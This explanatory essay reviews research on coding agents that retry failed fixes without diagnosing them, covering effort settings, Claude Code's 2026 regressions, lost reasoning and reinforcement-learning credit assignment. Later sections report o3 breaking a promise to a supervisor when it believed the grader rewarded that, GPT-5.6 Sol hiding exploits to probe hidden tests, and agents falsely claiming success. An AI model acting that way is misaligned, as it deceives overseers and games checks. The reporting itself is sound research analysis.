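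Most of these runs showed what Kim and colleagues call confused thrashing, in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of those edits survived into the final patch. Repeated retries without diagnosis would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a careful programmer's trial edits, removed once they had served their purpose.

In the other 97 runs, an intermediate edit resembled the developers' fix, and the agent later overwrote or damaged it. Five of those edits matched the developers' fix character for character, and all five passed when Kim and colleagues submitted them to the benchmark.

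Confused thrashing became more common as runs got longer, but the loss of a nearly correct fix did not, so the growing amount of text the model has to track doesn't explain that loss. The agent may never have known why its good edit was good, and so had no reason to keep it. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and they say their method captures things like forming a hypothesis only indirectly. Their proposed remedy doesn't depend on the explanation. They suggest saving the agent's work whenever an edit passes the existing tests, so that later edits can't destroy it.

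In another 33.0% of the 914 failures, the agent edited the right place with the wrong logic, and in 17.6% it changed the wrong function in the right file. Kim and colleagues warn that they separate wrong logic from coherence collapse by how much the text of the edits overlaps with the developers' fix, so the distinction doesn't show that agents reasoned differently in the two groups.

### Reading before editing, and the length of a run

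Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents (1 would be a perfect correlation). The share of the first ten steps spent editing had a correlation of −0.78 with tasks resolved. At the extremes, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps, while one using Claude 3 Opus began editing at once.

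This is weaker evidence for reading first than it seems, because Claude Opus 4.5 is a far stronger model than Claude 3 Opus and would probably have resolved more tasks whatever it did in the first nine steps. The evidence for testing is similarly limited. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing generally did better, but Trae resolved 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on testing.

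I find it more telling that the agents hardly varied these habits. The six that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined for this waited about equally long before editing, whether the eventual fix was large or small. So an agent that reads a lot of code before its first edit may just be doing what it always does, not reacting to something puzzling. Reading before the first edit also doesn't show what the agent does after that edit fails.

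Run length is even harder to interpret, although a long run seems like an obvious sign that an agent is repeating itself without making progress. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, and Liu and colleagues report 3.5 times as many steps in failures that came from flawed reasoning. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at 19 agents individually and found that every one took longer when it failed.

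But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. To remove this effect, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. However, the successes and failures on each task now came from different agents, so the difference may only reflect that stronger agents take more steps.

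Two SWE-agent runs on a Django bug with a one-line fix show that the number of steps is a poor guide to the quality of a run. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 took 36 steps. It found the right file but edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A 30-step limit would have cut off Claude's better run as well as GPT-4's.

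### Whether newer models still do it

Most of these runs used models from 2025 or earlier. The comparisons between agents are also hard to interpret. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) objects that earlier studies often gave each agent a different model, so either the model or the scaffold could explain the difference in results. Mehtiyev and Assunção could partly separate the two, and found that the model mattered more. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet between scaffolds changed its resolve rate by 19.4 percentage points, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the difference was only 0.9.

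The best-known evidence of change over time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by OpenAI's o1, from about a year later. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, and o1 in 2. Failures from abandoning the task too early rose from 8 runs to 16. These include runs in which the agent submitted an answer without checking it, or before looking at all the relevant code.

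Kwa and colleagues caution that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The scaffolds also differed, and o1's would by itself prevent a lot of repetition. GPT-4's scaffold ran whatever command the model proposed, while o1's had the model propose six commands, three of them deliberately ignoring its current plan, then score all six and run the best.

Even if the improvement is entirely real, it only means that agents repeat themselves less. Kwa and colleagues define the category as repeating a failed action *without trying other approaches*. An agent could leave this category by trying a new approach after every failure, without getting any better at diagnosing why the last one failed.

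For recent models, the largest collection is in Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. It has 143,209 runs by 117 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on recent GitHub issues. A program sorted every command into categories such as searching, editing and testing. Two of their measures sound like just what is needed:

- **Consecutive repeated failures** count how often an agent runs a failed command again straight away and it fails again. The commands have to be essentially identical, so this too misses an agent that tries something different each time.
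- **The unproductive tail** is the number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test. It includes reading the finished change one more time, which is a sensible thing to do.

Badertdinov and Golubev don't publish either measure model by model, so there is no ranking of current models to report. They do give the length of the tail for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which was about four to six actions at the effort settings they list. I wouldn't read that as good or bad, because there is little else to compare it with and the count includes useful checks. Badertdinov and Golubev also did not read the agents' reasoning, and their audit of the program covered single commands, not these two measures.

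Their other results suggest caution in drawing conclusions from counts. They found 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other, and every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked. On one issue that both models solved in all five attempts, Claude Opus 5 averaged 67 actions, 25 of them searching or reading. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged under 12, with fewer than 5 searching or reading. But one of Sol's commands printed up to 800 lines of a file at once, so Sol may have seen just as much code, even though a count of steps before the first edit would make it look careless.

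Liu and colleagues tested whether adding a reviewer to OpenHands would help more than switching to a newer model. The reviewer was a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reviewed the first copy's plans and history using the researchers' list of failure types. Together, the two copies solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve without a reviewer. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no reviewer solved 7.

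That second number, 7 out of 108 (6%), looks suspiciously low. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, OpenHands resolved 53.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.4% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the newer model must have solved at least 37% of the issues that the older one failed. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many issues the original agent would have solved on a plain second try. The reviewer may well have helped, but their comparison doesn't show that newer models need one as much as the old ones did.

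### Why there is still no rate

To count undiagnosed retries, someone has to judge whether the agent had an explanation for each failed attempt and whether it checked that explanation before the next change. A program that sorts commands can process 143,209 runs but can't make this judgement. Bouzenia and Pradel, and Liu and colleagues, read what the agents wrote, but they covered fewer than 300 issues in total and used models that are now old. Liu and colleagues have released their labels, so counting blind strategy switching for Claude 3.5 Sonnet should take little further work.

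On SWE-bench, strong models usually fail after finding the right code, so better search alone won't fix most of their failures. Identical repetition was common in GPT-4 and much rarer in o1, which fits what Hua, Yao and colleagues found in strong models from early 2026. Neither result shows whether current agents diagnose their failures. Four failed edits to the right function could be four guesses, or four hypotheses that the agent tested and rejected. I suspect undiagnosed retries are still common on hard tasks, mainly because so many runs end with a plausible patch for the wrong cause, but I wouldn't put a number on it.

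## How less thinking and lost reasoning change an agent's response to failure

Some undiagnosed retries may come from how people run an agent. Most current models generate reasoning, usually called thinking, before they answer or call a tool. An agent that thinks little may go straight from an error message to the next edit. An agent that can no longer see its earlier reasoning has no record of why it made its earlier edits, so it can't easily tell what their failure means. In March 2026, Anthropic changed both how much Claude Code thinks and how much of its earlier reasoning it can see, one of them by accident, and a heavy user had logs to check for the effects.

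### The complaint about Claude Code

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had been getting worse at complex engineering since February. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Claude generated the analysis attached to the complaint. The logs cover 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. They came from the programmer benvanik (2026), who also posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

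| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The second row is worrying because an agent that edits a file it hasn't read is guessing at its contents. But none of these rows counts retries after a failure. The analysis comes closest when it describes the agent editing the same file three or more times in quick succession, failing differently each time. benvanik gives no figures for this, and says it happened in all periods, sometimes for good reasons.

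Laurenzo's explanation centred on Claude Code hiding the text of the model's thinking from users, which began in early March. It hid more than half of the thinking blocks by 8 March and all of them by 12 March, about when the complaints became serious. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied that the change hid the thinking but did not reduce it, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. He pointed to two other changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and Claude Code had lowered its default effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into a request.

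The analysis supports Cherny's narrow point about the display. Each thinking block carries a signature, and in 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the thinking, so it can be used to estimate the length of hidden blocks too. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after Claude Code had hidden all thinking. So if thinking did shrink, it shrank before the hiding started. Cherny's reply about the display leaves open Laurenzo's broader claim that Claude was thinking less and working worse because of it.

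### What Anthropic found

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

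The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit and tool call. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for over an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could lose the reasoning behind its current work. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

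Losing its earlier reasoning could turn an agent's diagnosis into a series of guesses. Suppose an agent can't reach a database and changes the password to test whether the password is the problem, but the error stays the same. The agent can then rule out the password, provided it still has its reasoning. If that reasoning is gone, it sees a changed password and an error, with no record that the change was a test, and might well change the password again.

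The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from its instructions to test the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The limit may have hurt because an agent can announce its next edit in 25 words but can rarely give a hypothesis, the evidence for it and a prediction. However, the limit didn't apply to thinking, and Anthropic doesn't describe what the evaluation measured.

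### What the episode can establish

Only one of Anthropic's three changes, the lower default effort, came early enough to affect the fall to 2.0 files read per edit. The bug appeared three days after the period covered by that figure, and the length limit came two weeks after the logs ended.

Even the effort change came too late to explain most of the fall. Files read per edit were already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change on 4 March. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so a change of model, or adaptive thinking in particular, is an obvious candidate for the earlier cause.

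benvanik's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The ratio varied even within the "good" period, falling from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week. One of the most striking numbers in the complaint is partly an artefact. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but its author added each phrase only after Claude had used it, so the script couldn't catch a phrase before then.

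So the episode is some evidence that a change the user can't see may make an agent worse, but weaker evidence for how much thinking an agent needs before it edits. Anthropic confirmed that all three changes did harm, and it had trouble finding them. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. If an agent suddenly starts guessing, it makes sense to check for a recent update or a changed default before rewriting its instructions.

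Cherny later examined five transcripts from one user. Every request had been sent at high effort, so the lower default couldn't explain the errors. The turns in which Claude invented details, such as a version number and a list of packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny, posting as bcherny, suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another tried it and still got poor results.

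Five transcripts is a small sample, and Cherny was looking for an explanation of errors already known. Still, the good and bad turns came from the same sessions with the same settings, so comparing them avoids several of the problems with comparing February and March.

### The same model at different effort levels

Badertdinov and Golubev provide a much cleaner comparison because they varied the effort level while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 recent GitHub issues, twice at each of four effort levels, for 880 runs.

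| Average per run | Low | Medium | Xhigh (the highest tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Searching and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Editing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs with an inspection after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

More than half of the extra actions were searching and reading. The unproductive stretch after the agent had finished hardly changed in length. In another scaffold, GPT-5.5's action count rose similarly, from 24.2 at medium effort to 43.4 at xhigh.

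In the last row, "inspection" means running `git diff`, `git status` or `git show`, which display what the agent has changed. These commands can catch a mistake like RepairAgent's empty edit, but they can't show that an edit removes the cause of a bug, so the row makes the improvement in checking sound larger than it is. Test runs are more relevant to whether the bug is fixed, and they showed no clear increase.

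These results also cast doubt on lower default effort as the main reason for the fall in reads per edit that Laurenzo complained about. Dividing the share of actions spent reading files by the share spent editing gives about 1.4 reads per edit at high effort and 1.35 at medium. Even between low and xhigh, the ratio rises only from about 1.2 to 1.6. The model is newer and the tasks are different, so effort could have had a larger effect on Opus 4.6, but a fall from 6.6 to 2.0 is far larger than any of these differences.

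The bigger gaps are that Badertdinov and Golubev don't report how many tasks the agent solved at each effort level, and that the commands alone don't show why it read more. An agent at xhigh effort might read twice as much because it is testing a hypothesis or because it reads more of everything.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) says that Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each effort level. Effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before returning to the user. Higher effort therefore leads to more reading partly because of this training, and longer thinking alone might not have the same effect.

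This distinction may not matter much to someone running an agent. Hallie recommends higher effort when Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway. She recommends a more capable model when Claude had the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. At higher effort, Claude is also more likely to keep checking hypotheses after the first one seems to explain a bug, which is useful if that explanation is plausible but wrong, like many of the patches on SWE-bench.

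The name of an effort level isn't a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Anthropic's current documentation, *Effort*, lists medium as the default for Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 5, so a program that never sets the level runs one level lower after switching to the newer model. At lower levels, agents make fewer tool calls and tend to go directly to action. The highest level, max, often adds a lot of cost for a small gain and can lead to overthinking on some tasks.

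Even at high effort, the model can skip thinking when a request adds only the result of a tool call, such as a failed test. A high effort setting therefore makes an agent more likely to think about a failure, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Losing the reasons for earlier steps

The Claude Code bug deleted reasoning by mistake, but agents can lose it in normal use too. Companies store and accept reasoning in different forms, so an agent that switches from one company's model to another's may lose all of it. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured the effect of losing reasoning. They gave eight open models multi-turn tasks that require tool calls, and compared runs that kept the reasoning from earlier turns with runs that deleted it. Both sets of runs kept the tool calls and their results.

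The effect of the deletion ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. Size didn't predict the effect, since models with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) appeared near both ends of the range. Some models responded by repeating calls, which resembles what Claude Code's users saw, while others compensated for the deletion.

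*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller effect on a similar benchmark, where keeping earlier reasoning improved results by about 2% to 5%. Neither study covers debugging. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does include software engineering and reports especially large gains there. However, its models were designed to carry their reasoning forward, so they may depend on earlier reasoning more than most.

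But agents seem not to need most of their old reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step, a program removed up to 80% of that step's reasoning blocks, choosing the most predictable ones. The average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read a quarter less text.

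They then looked at which reasoning the agent still needed. When a conclusion appeared only in the agent's reasoning, the agent later reworked it, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3% of cases. When the conclusion also appeared in code, a file or a tool's output, the agent did so in 36.2% of cases. The two groups of cases could differ in other ways, but a few controlled tests were consistent with this pattern. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the agent's score, while clearing reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk did not.

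This suggests that a diagnosis is especially easy to lose. An edit survives in the file and a failed test survives in the output, but the reason for the edit and the list of causes the agent has already ruled out may exist only in its reasoning. This is an inference, because Wang, Luo and colleagues didn't test diagnoses separately. Google's old advice that engineers write down each idea and result would then apply to agents too, because an agent that records them in a file can recover them after the scaffold has deleted or shortened its history.

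### Underthinking in mathematics

In January 2025, before coding agents became common, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) described a related problem in reasoning models, called "underthinking". A model underthinks when it drops a promising approach too early and moves on to another. The researchers studied QwQ-32B-Preview and versions of DeepSeek-R1, mostly on competition mathematics, and split each response into "thoughts" wherever the model changed direction, often with a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often.

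A model that switches approaches often may be giving up on good ideas too soon, or it may have no good idea to pursue. To separate these cases, the researchers gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each thought could lead to it. By their judgement, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that could. However, a model that knows the answer may see promise that the original model had no way to recognise, and the judgements were right only about 82% of the time in a small check.

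Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response came after the first promising thought:

Underthinking score = average over all wrong responses of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

In one example, the model's first thought was sound and ended after 411 tokens, but the model continued to 7,681 tokens and then guessed. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A response with no correct thought scores 0, because the model had nothing worth pursuing. Stronger models didn't always score lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher (worse) than QwQ on two of the three test sets and lower on the third.

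To reduce switching, the researchers proposed penalizing the words that signal it. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, the researchers subtracted 3 from the scores of these words, which makes the odds of choosing one about 20 times lower. QwQ's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 38.3% to 44.1%.

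For DeepSeek-R1, the penalty cut switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so most of the switches were probably doing little harm. Telling the model to complete every idea and not give up halfway barely reduced the switching, and accuracy fell slightly.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, objected that a blanket penalty also discourages switches the model ought to make. When the model changes direction, their program has a second model score the thought the first one just left. If the score is high, the program rewinds to that point and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further. Otherwise it lets the switch stand. Accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks for all five models they tested. QwQ-32B, for example, went from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME.

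That gain amounts to three problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 responses per problem. Such averages would rarely equal a whole number of problems solved, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two AIME sets does. The direction of the results is plausible, but their exact size deserves some caution.

Neither team tested debugging, so applying their findings to coding agents is an inference. The findings somewhat resemble the 97 runs in which Kim and colleagues saw an agent overwrite an edit close to the developers' fix. But a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can finish a promising line of reasoning by thinking for longer. A coding agent often has to get more information from its environment. In the "sudo: not found" run, more thought might have led the agent to run `id -u`, but it could not have learned which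 account it was using by thought alone.

A penalty on switching could also make some agents worse. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the most wasteful behaviour was when agents kept trying to fix a cause they had misidentified, and those agents needed to switch sooner. A selective method would help only if the second model could tell a correct explanation of a bug from one that merely sounds right, which is the same judgement the agent got wrong.

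## How training can reward the next attempt more than the explanation

An agent with plenty of room to think may still skip the diagnosis if its training did little to reward one. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the finished work passes its tests. This outcome-only reward is easy to compute but, like a benchmark score, it is the same for a lucky guess as for a fix based on a diagnosis.

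### How an outcome-only reward credits each step

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In the form that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIPPLE*, use, each run gets an "advantage":

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the run's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in its group. Training then raises the probability of everything the model generated in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it for runs with a negative advantage.

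Suppose a program can't reach its database because its configuration file names the wrong server, and four runs try to repair it.

| Run | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the server name, port and timeout together without checking any of them, and happens to hit the right name | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Shows that the named server doesn't exist and corrects the name, but breaks another test with a careless edit | 0 | −0.58 |
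| 3 | Changes the password four times | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Stores the data in a file instead | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Another common formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of runs, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every step of run 1 gets +1.73, including the unfounded guess and the two needless edits. Every step of run 2 gets −0.58, including the check that found the cause, and so do the password changes in run 3.

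The problem is smaller over many groups than a single group suggests. Suppose the model passes 25% of the time overall and 40% of the time when it makes a sound diagnosis. If the advantages above are typical, a sound diagnosis earns +1.73 in 40% of its runs and −0.58 in the other 60%, an average of about +0.35. Training over many groups would therefore encourage diagnosis, even though it would penalise most individual diagnoses.

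So an outcome-only reward has no built-in bias against diagnosis, but it rewards diagnosis only as far as diagnosis raises the pass rate. A correct explanation earns no reward of its own. If fixes based on guesses pass the tests as often as fixes based on diagnoses, the reward doesn't favor diagnosis.

The formula also provides no training signal when all the runs in a group score the same, because every advantage is then zero. If all four runs fail, the one that came closest to finding the cause gets no credit for it. This matters because the tasks a model always fails are presumably the ones where its diagnosis most needs to improve.

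### What outcome-only training did to reflection

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on repairs to real software. First they used examples to teach it to interrupt its work with a written critique when the work was going wrong. They then trained that version with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including one that rewarded only the outcome, and compared the results.

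Xu and colleagues found that the rate at which the model started a reflection fell from 0.180 to 0.110 during outcome-only training. Their reference rate for how often the work had really gone off course was 0.15. They conclude that training reduced the model's opportunities to recover without improving its sense of when to reflect.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The model started out reflecting too often, so part of the drop was a correction. It ended about as far below the reference rate as it had started above it. They also tested each version on 1,200 saved situations, 800 with a recoverable mistake and 400 without. The outcome-trained model was slightly better at choosing when to reflect in these situations. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless reflections and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.60.

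They also divided each recovery into blocks (the decision to reflect, the diagnosis, and the corrective action) and looked at how much credit each block received. Of the blocks that failed their validity check, 38.4% still received positive credit. Under an outcome-only reward, a block gets the same advantage as its run, so these were bad recovery decisions in runs that did better than their group's average, like the guess in run 1. The figure covers only invalid blocks, so it isn't the share of all positive credit that was misplaced.

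This number also depends on who labels the blocks. Xu and colleagues' own training method never gives positive credit to a block it labels invalid, yet it scores 11.2% on the same measure, so the measure must use somewhat different labels from the training. The measure also doesn't count the opposite error, in which a sound diagnosis loses credit because the run failed.

The same study contains good evidence against the idea that outcome-only training ruins diagnosis.

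| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that match the evaluator's | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Later actions follow the diagnosis | 54.8% | 58.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro tasks resolved | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual tasks resolved | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved | 75.1% | 75.0% |

These changes are small and some could be noise, but all except the one in the last row are improvements. The model also generated about a tenth less text. So it reflected less often during training but diagnosed slightly better when tested. A version that rewarded diagnosis separately matched the evaluator 81.5% of the time, which suggests that an outcome-only reward does teach diagnosis, but slowly.

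### Recovery attempts in failed runs

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines what happens to an agent's attempts to recover when the run fails anyway. Its main experiments test small models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems rather than software repair. The models can run code to help with a calculation, and a recovery attempt usually means running code again after a crash.

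All four models retried more often in runs that ended with a wrong answer. Every step in such a run gets a negative advantage, even a retry whose code runs perfectly and comes before the mistake.

This study counts each run's reward once per turn, which changes the numbers from the database example. Suppose the successful run took 2 turns and the three failed runs took 6 each. The mean reward is then 2/20, or 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each successful turn gets +3.0 and each failed turn gets −0.33. The penalty per turn is smaller than before, but it applies to 18 turns.

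The paper proves that the total credit for tool calls is negative exactly when failed runs spend more tokens per turn on tool calls than successful runs do. If tool calls take 40 tokens per turn in the successful run and 60 in the failed ones, the credit is 80 × 3.0 for the success and 1,080 × −0.33 for the failures, for a total of −120. On balance, training then discourages the calls the model made, which can happen even when most runs succeed. Averaging over all tokens, as many implementations do, worsens this by giving long runs more weight. In 73.6% of training batches, that weighting turned the total from positive to negative.

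In one of the experiments, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully, so the penalties seem to have made it worse at using the tool. The paper's full method includes a correction that stops the total from going negative. Removing it lowered the smallest Qwen model's average accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%, so the penalties probably cause some of the harm.

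Applying these findings to coding agents requires inference. When a repair fails, outcome-only training penalises a good diagnostic command along with the fourth password change, though only the password change deserves it. Such training discourages undiagnosed retries when they fail but reinforces them when one happens to work. Whether it favours them overall depends on how often they pass compared with attempts that follow a diagnosis, which neither study measures.

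### Does training reward apparent progress?

A popular explanation for why agents retry without diagnosing the failure is that training rewards the appearance of progress. This could mean that tests reward removing the symptom, that human raters prefer a quick, confident next step, or that models learn to produce whatever their grader scores highly. These are separate claims, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

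#### Tests reward removing the symptom

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists symptom suppression among the ways a wrong fix can pass a test that reproduces a bug. If the test checks for an exception, for instance, the patch can catch and discard it.

Reviewers have found many faulty patches that pass automatic checks. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which automated systems found and repaired security flaws. It reports that 20 of 53 patches from one agent, and 26 of 57 from another, passed every automatic check but had faults that only manual review caught. Some of these patches suppressed the crash without fixing the underlying defect. Others fixed only one route to the bug or changed what the program did, so these totals overstate how many patches merely suppressed a symptom.

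Automatic checks can also miss differences in quality between agents. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 security bugs. They reran the input that caused each crash, ran the project's tests, and tried mutated versions of the crashing input. These checks found no statistically significant difference between the two agents. Experts then compared patches for the 144 bugs where both agents had passed, without knowing which agent wrote each patch. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and found more root-cause fixes among Kumushi's.

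A reward built from those checks would have scored the two agents about the same. None of these three works compares models before and after training, so the claim that training on such rewards makes symptom fixes more common is still an inference. Wang and colleagues point out that human programmers often fix symptoms too, so models could have learned the habit from human code.

#### Human raters prefer a prompt and confident next step

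Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper about language models in general, argues that this process rewards confidence because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty and often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one.

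This is the weakest of the three claims. The paper makes an argument but measures nothing, and it isn't about coding. Even if raters prefer a confident tone, they may not prefer a quick new patch to an explanation of why the last one failed. A programmer who has watched two fixes fail might value the explanation more. Claude Code's users aren't paid raters, but they objected when Anthropic lowered the default effort to shorten their waits.

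#### Models learn to please the grader

The evidence here is much better, though it isn't about retries. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether models learn to aim for whatever they believe the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, a model aiming for reward behaves the same as one aiming to serve the user.

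The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and users prefer different coding styles. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. If each copy adopts the grader's preferred style in its own documents, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

The experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training continued. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

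One evaluation had the model promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then gave it a task with an incentive to break the promise. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when told that the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and 9% of the time when told that the grader rewards honesty over finishing the task. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%.

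Reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the link to undiagnosed retries is an inference, and not an especially strong one. On the ordinary programming exercises, which come closest to repair work, the increase in sensitivity was smaller and the evidence was mixed. No evaluation checked whether the model diagnosed its failures. A model that is more sensitive to its grader still has to pass the tests, so it has a reason to diagnose a bug whenever that is the surest way to pass them.

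Grader-pleasing predicts cheating more directly. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In a log, submissions like these might look like a series of ordinary attempts. Zhao and colleagues found false claims of success in runs that were past recovery, which would also fit grader-pleasing, although they didn't test what caused the claims.

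Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, suggest a simpler explanation: training agents to complete tasks teaches them to keep trying. In their experiments, agents often continued even after tool output showed that they needed outside help to make progress. But the study didn't compare training methods, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

### Why the next proposal sounds as sure as the last

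No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly measure how an agent's confidence changes from one failed fix to the next on the same bug, though two studies come fairly close.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine small programming jobs in a row. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and could decline any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could solve about half of them, and left its earlier results in view. Every model stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time. GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and learned to decline about half the jobs. So failure does reduce confidence in some models, but not by enough. (These were new jobs each time, and the models had to answer without hidden reasoning.)

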